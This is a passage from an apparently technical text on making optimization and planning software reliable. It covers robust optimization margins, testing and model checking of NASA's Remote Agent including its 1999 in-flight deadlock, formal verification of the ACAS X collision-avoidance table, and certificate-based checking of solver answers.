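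Ben-Haim also asks where the prior is supposed to come from, and suggests setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the option that can withstand the largest error before falling below it. If the firm above needs to save at least $120,000, plan A can fall short of its estimate by 1.5 times its standard error and plan B by 2 times, so plan B is safer. If the firm needs $135,000, the figures are 0.75 and 0.5, so plan A is safer. This is a sensible way to protect a budget, but it replaces the difficulty of choosing a prior with that of choosing a minimum.

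### Small errors and broken constraints

Errors in the constraints can also make the best plan unworkable. As the previous section explained, the best plan usually meets several constraints exactly, with nothing to spare. If the errors in a constraint's numbers are as likely to help as to hurt, each of these constraints has about an even chance of failing. With ten such constraints and independent errors, the chance that all ten hold is about one in a thousand.

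How badly a constraint fails depends on the size of its terms. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) studies 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a standard collection for testing solvers. One of them, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) print its constraint 372 in full in *Robust Optimization*. The constraint requires a weighted sum of quantities to be at least 23.387405. Most of the weights, such as −8.598819 and −84.644257, look like measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be accurate to seven digits.

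In the solver's answer, seven of these uncertain terms are not zero, and together they come to about −104,934.9. One other term, whose weight is exactly 1, contributes 104,958.3. The constraint therefore holds exactly:

104,958.3 − 104,934.9 = 23.4

The required 23.4 is a small difference between two very large numbers. If every uncertain weight is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum falls by 104.9, about 450% of the requirement. (An earlier article by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, *Robust optimization* (2002), gives the error as 0.01%, but the arithmetic fits 0.1%.)

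Errors rarely all fall in the harmful direction, so the book also reports a test with 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%. The constraint failed in half of the trials. The shortfall was more than 150% of the requirement in 18% of the trials, and the mean shortfall was 125%. That mean fits only the trials in which the constraint failed, and counting the successful trials as zero lowers it to about 63%. Either way the plan is useless, because a shortfall of more than 100% means that the sum, which should be at least 23.4, is negative.

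Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested all 90 problems with much smaller random errors of 0.01%. They treated a coefficient as uncertain only if it was in an inequality constraint and wasn't a simple fraction. In 13 problems the solver's answer violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of the required amount. In six of those the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

This is good evidence that the effect is real, but weaker evidence of how common it is. The other 77 problems had no violation above 50%, and a collection made for testing solvers isn't a random sample of the models businesses use. The researchers also had to guess from how a number looked whether it was uncertain. However, few businesses know their costs or travel times to within 0.01%.

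The same thing can happen when the data are right but nobody can carry out the plan precisely. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna from 40 rings, choosing how strongly to amplify each one. They wanted a sensitivity between 0.9 and 1 in one range of directions and as little as possible in most others. On paper, the best design had an unwanted sensitivity of at most 0.018. When they changed the amplification of each ring at random by up to 0.1%, that figure rose to between 97 and 536. Such small errors can do this much damage only if the design adds up enormous signals that almost cancel, much as PILOT4 does.

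### Building in a margin

Robust optimization requires a plan to satisfy its constraints for every set of numbers within a chosen range, which researchers call the uncertainty set. Take a constraint Σaⱼxⱼ ≥ b in which each coefficient aⱼ may be off by a fraction ε in either direction. Each term aⱼxⱼ can then fall by at most ε|aⱼ||xⱼ|. In the worst case every term does so, and the constraint still holds if:

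Σaⱼxⱼ − εΣ|aⱼ||xⱼ| ≥ b

The subtracted sum is a safety margin that depends on the size of the individual terms, even when their total is small. Replacing each |xⱼ| with a new variable yⱼ, and adding the constraint −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ, keeps the problem a linear program.

A case with two variables shows what the margin does. One pump fills a tank at about 100 litres an hour and can run for up to 10 hours. Another empties it at about 99 litres an hour. The operator wants to run the second pump for as long as possible but must leave at least 10 litres in the tank. With x hours of filling and y hours of emptying, the problem is:

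maximize y subject to 100x − 99y ≥ 10, 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 and y ≥ 0

The best answer is 10 hours of each, which puts in 1,000 litres, takes out 990 and leaves exactly 10. If each rate may be off by 1%, the first pump might supply only 990 litres while the second could remove 999.9, and the tank would run dry. The robust constraint is:

100x − 99y − 0.01(100x + 99y) ≥ 10

This simplifies to 99x − 99.99y ≥ 10. With 10 hours of filling, the second pump can run for 9.80 hours. The operator gives up 2% of the pumping time to guard against an error that could otherwise have used up more than the whole reserve.

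Margins in PILOT4 worsen the objective only slightly for the same reason. Making the sum 105 higher changes it by only 0.1% of the quantities that make it up, even though the requirement itself is just 23.4. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found that protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1% never worsened the objective by more than 1%.

### What protection costs

Protecting against errors worsens the planned result more when the errors are larger or the alternatives are worse. The firm from the first section, with 11 tonnes to move, planned to use one truck and three vans at a cost of 235. If any vehicle might carry 10% less than its nominal capacity, that plan is no longer safe, and the cheapest safe one is one truck and four vans for 280, which is 19% more. A robust version of the antenna had an unwanted sensitivity of 0.110, about six times the calculated figure for the original design.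 But the original never achieves that figure in practice, and the robust antenna still worked with errors of 2%.

Comparing a robust plan's guaranteed profit with the original plan's predicted profit therefore overstates the cost of robustness. In an example from Ben-Tal and colleagues, a company can extract a drug's active ingredient from either of two raw materials. One costs $9,995 per gram of ingredient, but its ingredient content varies by 2%. The other costs $10,000 per gram and varies by 0.5%. An ordinary optimizer chooses only the cheaper material, which saves 0.05%, and predicts a profit of $8,820. If the content is 2% low, the company makes less of the drug and loses more than a fifth of that profit. The robust plan uses only the steadier material and guarantees $8,295, 6% less than the prediction. But if high and low content are equally likely, the original plan earns 11% less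 than predicted on average, so the robust plan is more profitable.

A margin for the worst case can still be excessive, especially in a constraint with many uncertain numbers, since they are unlikely to all go wrong together. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas, one of the researchers behind Boston's bus routes, and Melvyn Sim proposed an adjustable form of protection. The user picks a number Γ, and the plan must remain feasible if any Γ of the coefficients in a constraint take their worst values. Instead of subtracting every term ε|aⱼ||xⱼ|, the constraint subtracts only the Γ largest. For the two pumps, the choices are:

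| Γ | Protection | Hours of emptying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10.00 |
| 1 | either rate may be 1% off | 9.90 |
| 2 | both rates may be 1% off | 9.80 |

The plan will often still meet its constraints when more than Γ coefficients are wrong, because some errors offset others. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that a constraint with n uncertain coefficients fails is at most e^(−Γ²/2n). With 100 coefficients, a Γ of 30 limits that chance to about 1%. If all the terms are of similar size, the safety margin is then only 30% of what the worst case would require. The problem also remains a linear program, or an integer program if it began as one.

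The formula helps less when a plan depends on only a few uncertain terms. Constraint 372 in PILOT4 has 27 uncertain coefficients, but only seven affect the solver's answer. For a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives a Γ of about 16. Because this exceeds seven, the method gives the same margin at the solver's answer as full protection. This is more a weakness of the formula than of the method, since a user can choose a smaller Γ and test the resulting plan by simulation.

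The more serious assumption is that the errors are independent. Heavy rain slows every bus in a city on the same morning, and a margin that relies on delays cancelling out will be too small that day. Shared errors are harmless when choosing between plans they affect equally, but dangerous when they all push a plan toward violating the same constraint. Ben-Tal and colleagues add that for a problem such as PILOT4, nobody knows how likely the different errors are, only that the true numbers lie within some range. This uncertainty is an argument for full protection when it worsens the objective value by less than 1%.

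### Errors outside the chosen range

A robust plan's guarantee covers only the uncertainty set, which someone has to choose. Ben-Tal and colleagues assume that the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the real data fall inside that set. They compare widening the set to making the parts of a bridge 30 to 50% thicker than calculations require. They also describe an extension that limits how quickly constraint violations grow once the data leave the set.

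In Louisville, the routing firm allowed 30 seconds per stop, while the district had guessed 60. A plan robust to errors of 20% would have allowed for stops of up to 36 seconds, and would still have failed if the district was right. The firm would have needed the same information to choose a range wide enough to include 60 as to choose the right number, such as timings of real buses over a few mornings.

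Robust optimization also can't protect anything the model leaves out. People chose Louisville's limit of 40 minutes between a bus's arrival and the opening bell, so the limit had no measurement error to guard against. Allowing for uncertain travel times would have moved the planned arrivals a little away from the limit, but children could still have waited almost 40 minutes outside a locked school. No margin on travel times would have added the missing stops at daycare centres.

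## Testing and formally verifying decision software before use

Louisville put its bus routes into service almost untested. Engineers in spaceflight and aviation test decision software far more thoroughly, and they sometimes prove mathematically that parts of it are correct. Two of the best-documented cases are the Remote Agent, which controlled a NASA spacecraft in May 1999, and ACAS X, which tells airline pilots how to avoid a collision. Formal methods exposed serious errors in both, but they covered only part of each system. The Remote Agent froze in flight because of the same kind of error researchers had already found in another part of its code.

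### How the Remote Agent worked

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test 12 new technologies. One of them, the Remote Agent, was software that received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids or running the ion engine, and worked out the commands on board. Controllers usually send a spacecraft a detailed, timed list of commands instead. A planner turned the goals for the next stretch of the mission into a schedule. An executive broke the schedule into commands, sent them and monitored progress. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the hardware, inferred what had failed and recommended a repair. If the executive could neither carry out a plan nor repair it, it put the spacecraft into a safe idle state and requested a new plan.

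Nobody on the ground could intervene between planning and execution, so the developers had to show in advance that the planner would not produce a wrong plan or run out of time before finishing a plan.

### Testing a planner with billions of possible inputs

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the health of the camera and the time the spacecraft needs to turn. Several of these could take a huge number of values, so the testers picked a few for each. These still gave roughly 30 billion combinations, before removing impossible ones, and the team ran 289 tests.

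It chose them using all-pairs testing. Three on/off switches, for example, have eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings: one with all three switches off, and one for each way of turning exactly two on. These tests expose any fault that depends on one or two switches, but miss a fault that appears only when all three are on. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a few hundred can cover a system with 80 parameters.

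A pair test differs from normal conditions in many ways, so the cause of a failure is hard to find. The team therefore added tests that each changed one parameter from a working baseline. The final set included 126 pair tests, 119 single-change tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces.

A program then checked every plan. One set of checks came from the planner's own domain model and could reveal only faults in the planner's search. The other came from separate requirements, which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in plain English, and could also reveal mistakes in the domain model. The tests found these bugs:

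| Kind of bug | Single-change tests | Added by pair tests | Other tests, or by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Wrong plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Pair tests added about a quarter to the number of bugs found with single changes. Smith and colleagues infer that testing combinations of three would add even fewer. This is plausible, but the table can include only bugs that somebody found. The pair tests missed one bug that depended on three values together: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next chance to take navigation photographs, and the length of the turn toward the first asteroid. The team found it by luck while integrating the planner with the rest of the software.

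Other gaps came from wrong assumptions about the mission. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the tests assumed a spacecraft turn took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. About two months before the flight, mission managers ruled out switching off the camera and limited the use of the engine, so the team had to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one. The shorter schedule had less slack, so the planner had to undo more of its choices and sometimes ran out of time.

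The engineers had no time left to repeat all the tests for the new scenario. Instead, they studied the domain model and identified 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change. They wrote 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a fallback procedure for those times. In the earlier tests, a tester had chosen most of the values by intuition rather than from the structure of the problem.

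Human labour limited the number of tests more than computing time did. Of the 5.6 work-weeks in a full test cycle, updating the tests after software changes took 3, reviewing the results took 1.5, and running the tests took only 0.1. The most realistic equipment could run just ten tests in four weeks, so the team did most of its testing on simulators. The planner had no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests exercise, but the team knew of no equivalent for a planner's domain model.

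### Model checking the executive

The executive ran many tasks at once, which created a different testing problem. Two ten-step tasks can interleave in 184,756 orders. A test runs one of these orders, and the tester usually can't choose which. A model checker explores every order and saves work by combining those that lead to the same state.

*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how NASA researchers applied the SPIN model checker to part of the executive in April and May 1997. SPIN cannot read Lisp, the language of the executive, and a full program has too many states to explore. The researchers therefore rewrote about 3,000 lines of Lisp as a 500-line model with only a few tasks.

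The model mainly covered a lock table, which prevents tasks from interfering with each other. For example, a task that needs the camera on locks that condition so that no other task can turn the camera off. Because conditions can still fail unexpectedly, a background process called a daemon compares the lock table with a database of what is currently true on the spacecraft. The daemon sleeps until the table or the database changes.

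The researchers wrote down two properties:

- A task releases all its locks before it ends.
- If a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it eventually stops.

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in different versions of the model, taking at most 20 seconds. For each violation, it printed the steps that led to it. The study found five errors. One broke the rule about releasing locks, because the daemon could interrupt a task just as the task was releasing a lock. Three broke the rule about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made the program do some work twice.

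One of the three was in the daemon itself. Before going to sleep, the daemon checked a running count of events, to make sure that nothing had changed while it was busy. With an invented count of 7, the error works like this:

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the system | Event count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the lock table consistent | | 7 |
| 2 | compares the count with its last record, also 7, and finds no change | | 7 |
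| 3 | | a locked condition fails and the system signals an event | 8 |
| 4 | goes to sleep until the next event | | 8 |

The wake-up signal arrives at step 3, when the daemon is still awake, so it has no effect. The daemon then sleeps through a failure it is meant to catch. If step 3 comes slightly earlier, the daemon detects the change from the count, and if it comes slightly later, the signal wakes the daemon. The remedy is to put the test and the wait in a critical section, which no other task can interrupt. The same error can occur in any program that checks a condition and then acts on it, including an agent that checks a booking and then cancels it.

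The Remote Agent's programmers said they probably would not have found these errors otherwise. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one week.

### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on 17 May 1999. Its planner's search soon took a different course from the one in ground tests, which worried the team. The cause was a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the test equipment, so the planner had a slightly different problem to solve, which it solved correctly.

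At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as expected. Two tasks in the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other, a condition called deadlock. One of them, like the daemon, tested for new events and then waited, and its signal had arrived after the test but before the wait. The daemon would have been woken by the next change, but this task could receive no further signal, because the other task sent one only after receiving a reply.

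The error had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing, although Nayak and colleagues say it had thousands of chances to occur on the ground. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because 3,000 independent trials without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Even that bound applies only if the timing in flight matches the timing on the ground, and small differences in the hardware or in other running programs can change that timing.

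NASA's model-checking group then tried to find the error, knowing only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. The group received the executive's source code on a Friday. Some members read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who had no hint about where the error was, built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock.

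This case shows that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion. It is weaker evidence that the group would have found the error before the flight, since members of both teams recognized the pattern from 1997 and used it to narrow the search. The group had not checked this code earlier because its 1997 project was a trial of the method with no mandate to check the whole executive, and because programmers wrote the faulty code after the project ended. Searching new code for the known pattern would probably have taken much less work than modelling all of it.

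### The off-switch and the rejected patch

An assurance case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The Remote Agent's case allowed for errors in the software. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut the software down completely. The software could therefore do harm only by sending improper commands or by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity. The team tested excessive resource use with a script that deliberately caused it. To guard against improper commands, specialists reviewed the commands from the normal scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

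Evidence that software can't do serious damage is much easier to gather than evidence that it always works. In this case the argument held, because the deadlock left the spacecraft healthy and controllers stopped the experiment. An off-switch gives less protection when stopping is dangerous, for example during a landing.

By Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause, and they soon had a patch. The Remote Agent had already met about 70% of the experiment's objectives, so the team designed a six-hour scenario for the rest and tested it overnight with the patch. Mission managers accepted the scenario but rejected the patch because it hadn't been tested enough. They knew what the old error would do and thought it very unlikely to recur within six hours, whereas a faulty patch might have done something nobody expected. The team also prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives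 if the deadlock returned. It did not, and Friday's run completed the remaining objectives, although a problem in other software interrupted the engine's start-up.

The refusal fit how the team had handled late fixes for months. From January 1999, a board voted on every proposed change to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, including six of the last ten, because each fix would alter software that had already passed several rounds of tests. The team often kept a known bug and restricted the scenario to avoid triggering it.

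### Errors that disappear in the model

Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out errors when they reduced 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Every error they found in the model was also in the code, but they had no proof that the model contained every error in the code. An exhaustive search of the model therefore did not show that the code was correct.

A simplification can also create false errors. The real event count can rise without limit, which gives the program infinitely many states. In the model they built after the flight, the researchers made the count run 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. Three new events therefore leave the count where it started, so the model could miss a change that the real program would detect.

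They later built a tool that replaces the numbers with true-or-false statements, such as "the task's recorded count equals the current count". When a new event arrives, this statement becomes false if it was true. If it was already false, the tool may not be able to tell whether it stays false, so the model checker tries both possibilities. The simplified program can do everything the original can, and possibly more, so checking it can raise false alarms but does not miss violations of the properties under test. The user still has to choose useful statements, because a poor choice produces a model too vague to show whether those properties hold.

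Researchers have also applied model checking to the domain models that planners use. *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) cites such work on both the Remote Agent's planner and Livingstone. In the delivery example from the first section, suppose somebody forgets to state that loading a package removes it from the city. The planner still returns the correct three steps, so testing that plan doesn't reveal the mistake. A model checker can find it as soon as the package is on the truck, but only if somebody has thought to include the rule "the package is never in two places".

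Sometimes the domain model doesn't contain all the constraints. In MrSPOCK, a planner for the European spacecraft Mars Express, the domain model requires maintenance to take place at the farthest point of an orbit, but a separate, specialized program enforces the rule that two to five orbits must pass between maintenance sessions. Checking the domain model alone can't show that plans obey that rule, so Cesta and colleagues also added a check of the finished plans.

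### How ACAS X chooses its advice

The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large passenger aircraft must carry. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing so, but never to turn. They are meant to prevent another aircraft, called the intruder, from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Engineers designed TCAS around the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table that an optimizer calculated in advance.

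The calculation starts from a probabilistic model of how two aircraft may climb, descend or turn during an encounter. A near collision receives a large negative score and an advisory receives a small one, because needless alerts distract pilots. The value of giving advice a in situation s is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here R is the immediate score, P is the chance that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the value of the best advice available in s′. The method, dynamic programming, starts at the end of an encounter, where the outcome is known, and works backward.

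Suppose a near collision scores −1,000 and an advisory −1. Late in an encounter, the chance of a near collision is 2% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it tells the pilot to climb. The expected score is −20 for silence and −2 for the advisory, so the system issues the advisory. A few seconds earlier, the danger had a 90% chance of passing without any action. The expected score for waiting was then 0.1 × −2 = −0.2, better than the −1 for an immediate advisory. The optimizer therefore tends to delay its advice, which affects the results of the later proofs.

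### Proving that advice is safe

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the system's developers on a version called run 13. Its table was too large for a direct proof, so they calculated, for each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following it can't lead to a near collision. They then compared these safe regions with the table.

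The calculation follows the least that an obedient pilot may do. Suppose the system advises a climb rate of u, the aircraft is now climbing at v, and the pilot accelerates at a. The height gained after t seconds is:

vt + at²/2 until t = (u − v)/a

ut − (u − v)²/2a after that

An aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The model assumes it accelerates at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared, so it needs at most about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. If an intruder approaches head-on at the same height, closing at 800 feet per second, the advice is safe only if the intruder is more than about 4,950 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, that distance rises to about 8,950 feet. The actual proof is more cautious because it allows for the pilot climbing or descending the wrong way during the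 delay.

The researchers proved the result in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. The proof covers every way of obeying an advisory, including climbing faster than requested. It also covers any series of advisories, if each is safe when the system issues it.

They wrote each safe region in two forms. One requires the aircraft to be far enough apart "at every time t", which is convenient for a proof but slow to evaluate. The other divides the region into cases that a computer can check with simple arithmetic. A further proof shows that the two forms are equivalent, so the formula compared with the table describes the same region as the one in the safety proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses this pair of formulas and notes that only the second would be fast enough for a real aircraft.

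### Fifteen billion counterexamples

The table has scores for every combination of 45 relative heights, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of the previous advisory. The researchers checked every combination. A counterexample is a combination where the table's advice fails the safety formula but some other advice would pass.

| | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
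|---|---|---|
| Points examined | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Safe, or no advice provably safe | 633,430,949,641 | 632,951,653,646 |
| Counterexamples | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The remaining 97.7% are not all safe, because they include situations in which no advice satisfies the formula. The 2.3% may also be too low as a rate. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) report similar counts but say they applied this check only to the points with no earlier advisory in effect. There were about 196 billion of those, and 15 billion is nearly 8% of them.

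In one counterexample, the table's advice creates the danger. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate, 4,000 feet away horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If neither changes course, they reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally, and pass each other 10 seconds later with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But the table advises "do not climb". The pilot levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the intruder descends to 89 feet above the pilot's starting height, and the two pass within 67 feet of each other.

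The developers traced this largely to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft would meet, and began improving those estimates. Their simulations had independently exposed a very similar case, so the proof was not the only way to find such errors.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious, because the proof assumed the pilot would follow each advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second and often waits by design. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second set of conditions, which allow an advisory if a later one can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration.

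In one of these, both aircraft are descending and the intruder is 300 feet above, 1,500 feet away and descending faster. The table's advice is to keep descending. An immediate climb would work, but if the pilot follows the advice, it soon becomes too late to climb, and even the strongest later order to descend can't get the pilot clear in time. The developers received a selection of such cases to use as stress tests. This is perhaps the project's most practical result, since random simulation would rarely produce them.

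### What the ACAS X proofs left out

Checking all the points against 16 combinations of delay and acceleration took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. The proofs required a lot of manual algebra, but they can be reused for later versions of the table because they don't depend on its contents.

Even so, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison "a (thorough) test" of the table and not a verification. In flight, ACAS X usually encounters situations between the stored points and averages the scores around them. Suppose three kinds of advice, A, B and C, score 10, 0 and 6 at one point, and 0, 10 and 6 at the next. Halfway between them, A and B average 5 and C averages 6, so the system chooses C, which was best at neither point. Checking only the advice chosen at the stored points would not reveal whether C is safe halfway between them.

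The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those for nearby ground or coordination with the other aircraft's system, and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. The proofs assumed that neither aircraft turns and that the intruder keeps a constant speed. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the last two assumptions by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved conditions under which the pilot receiving advice always has a manoeuvre that avoids a near collision. They still had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft.

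Even a complete proof that the table's advice is safe does not help pilots at altitudes where the system is designed to withhold that advice. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near an airport in Washington. ACAS X, which US and European regulators now permit, would not have told the pilots to climb or descend, according to testimony by its project leader, Neal Suchy, reported by FlightGlobal. Both ACAS X and TCAS withhold such instructions at low altitude and would have given only a warning of nearby traffic. NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), a presentation by the US accident investigation board, concludes that the altitude limit could be lower for ACAS X. AIN (2026) reports that the board also wants ACAS X installed on new aircraft and used to replace TCAS on aircraft that now have to carry it.

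## Checking a solver's answer with a certificate

A collision avoidance system has to advise a pilot within a second, so engineers must establish beforehand that its advice is safe. A firm planning next month's deliveries has time to check each answer before using it, which is usually much easier than proving the solver correct. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, describe a large open-source solver for integer programs and consider it currently impossible to formally verify a program this complex. *Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) proposes the more realistic goal of certifying each answer.

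A certificate is extra output from a solver that lets a much simpler program, the checker, confirm the answer. Proof logging is the practice of writing a certificate during the search. If the checker is correct, a bug in the solver can leave the user without an answer, but it can't make the user accept a wrong one.

Anyone can check some answers without extra output from the solver, by replaying a plan or testing a schedule against its constraints. But the claim that no plan exists, or that no better plan exists, is about every alternative, so inspecting the answer doesn't confirm it.

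### A certificate for a linear program

Take this small problem:

maximize 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and x, y ≥ 0

A solver returns x = 3 and y = 1, which gives 11. Substituting the numbers confirms that the answer is feasible and worth 11, but not that it is the best. For that, the solver also returns a multiplier for each constraint, here 2 and 1. The checker multiplies and adds:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2 × 4 + 3

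This simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11. Every feasible choice of x and y satisfies both constraints, so it also satisfies their weighted sum, and no feasible choice can give a value above 11. The check takes only a little arithmetic and doesn't depend on how the solver found the answer.

Suppose a faulty solver returns x = 2 and y = 2, worth 10, as the best answer, along with the multipliers 1 and 2. The weighted sum is 3x + y ≤ 10, which doesn't prove that 3x + 2y is at most 10, so the checker rejects the answer. No other multipliers could prove this answer is the best, because a better one exists.

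Every linear program with a best solution has multipliers that prove the solution is best. They are the shadow prices from the section on objectives, so raising the limit from 4 to 5 would raise the best value by 2. Multipliers can also prove that a problem has no solution. If someone adds the constraint x + y ≥ 5, combining it with x + y ≤ 4 gives the contradiction 4 ≥ 5.

### Certificates for integer programs

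Multipliers alone are usually not enough when the quantities must be whole numbers. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) introduced a certificate format for these problems, called VIPR, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*. Apart from checking the solution itself, a VIPR checker needs only three kinds of step: adding multiples of constraints, rounding a limit when everything else in the constraint is a whole number, and splitting the problem into cases that cover every possibility.

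All three appear in a proof that the firm from the first section can't move its 11 tonnes for less than 235. With T trucks and V vans, the cost is 100T + 45V and the capacity constraint is 5T + 2V ≥ 11. The proof splits on the number of trucks:

| Case | Argument | Cost is at least |
|---|---|---|
| T ≤ 1 | 22.5 times the capacity constraint, combined with 12.5 times T ≤ 1 | 247.5 − 12.5 = 235 |
| T = 2 | the vans must carry 1 tonne, so V ≥ 0.5, which rounds up to V ≥ 1 | 200 + 45 = 245 |
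| T ≥ 3 | 100 times T ≥ 3 | 300 |

Every whole number of trucks falls into one of the three cases, so no plan costs less than 235. A certificate for a real problem can have millions of steps, but each is as simple as these.

### Proofs from satisfiability solvers

Proof logging is most mature for satisfiability (SAT) solvers. These programs look for a way to set true-or-false variables so that every clause in a list holds. Engineers use them to verify chips and software, and some planners translate planning problems into this form. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses that can't all hold:

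1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The proof adds two more lines. Line 5 is "x", which follows from clauses 1 and 2 because if x were false, clause 1 would require y and clause 2 would forbid it. Line 6 is a contradiction, which follows from lines 3, 4 and 5 because x is true, so clause 3 requires y and clause 4 forbids it.

The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) made DRAT that contest's only proof format. A DRAT proof lists the new clauses but not the earlier ones they depend on, so the checker has to search for those. A proof in a later format, LRAT, lists them too, as the example does. Its checker doesn't have to search, so it can be small enough for researchers to prove it correct.

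The VeriPB format works with linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, which suits arguments that involve counting. Suppose three deliveries each need a driver, and two drivers can each make at most one delivery. Adding the delivery constraints shows that at least three assignments are needed, and adding the driver constraints shows that at most two are possible, which is a contradiction. A proof that uses only steps like those in the four-clause example grows exponentially as the number of drivers increases. A VeriPB proof can also show that no better answer exists. In the pipeline that the SAT Competition (2026) documents, VeriPB rewrites the proof in a more restricted form, and CakePB, a formally verified program, then checks it.

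### Plans and impossible plans

A plan is its own certificate, so a validator such as VAL, which checked the language models' plans in the first section, needs no extra output from the planner.

Proving that no plan exists takes more. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates for this in 2017. In their basic form, the certificate is a set of states with three properties:

- The starting state is in the set.
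- No goal state is in the set.
- No action leads out of the set.

In the delivery example, suppose there is no road out of Paris. The set contains two states, one with the package in the city and one with it on the truck. The truck is in Paris in both. Loading and unloading only switch between these states, and driving is impossible, so the package can never reach London. For a realistic problem the set may have billions of states, so the certificate describes it with a formula instead of a list.

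*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) presents planners that return a plan with a proof that no better plan exists. The proof checker VeriPB can check this proof. Plans are usually short, but *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) explains that certificates that a plan is optimal or that no plan exists can grow exponentially with the size of the planning problem, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong.

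### Rounding errors in integer programming

Most computers store fractions in binary with about 16 significant digits, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Solvers for integer programs therefore treat a constraint as satisfied, or a number as whole, if the error is below a small tolerance, which is 0.000001 by default in SCIP.

Solvers accept values that are very close to whole numbers as whole, which can cause serious errors when a problem mixes large and small numbers. Suppose x is the number of tonnes passing through a depot, y is 1 if a firm opens the depot and 0 if it doesn't, and the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000y is meant to keep goods out of a closed depot. The solver can set y to 0.000001, which it accepts as 0. The constraint then lets one tonne through the closed depot, and the firm's plan includes almost none of the cost of opening it.

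Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, measured how often such errors occur. They ran a basic version of SCIP on 57 easy problems and 50 that other researchers had selected as numerically difficult, and checked each decision to accept a solution or discard a branch. Every decision was correct in 55 of the easy problems but in only 25 of the difficult ones. In some cases the final answer was badly wrong:

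| Problem | SCIP's lowest cost | Exact lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| bernd2 | 11,209 | 113,091 |
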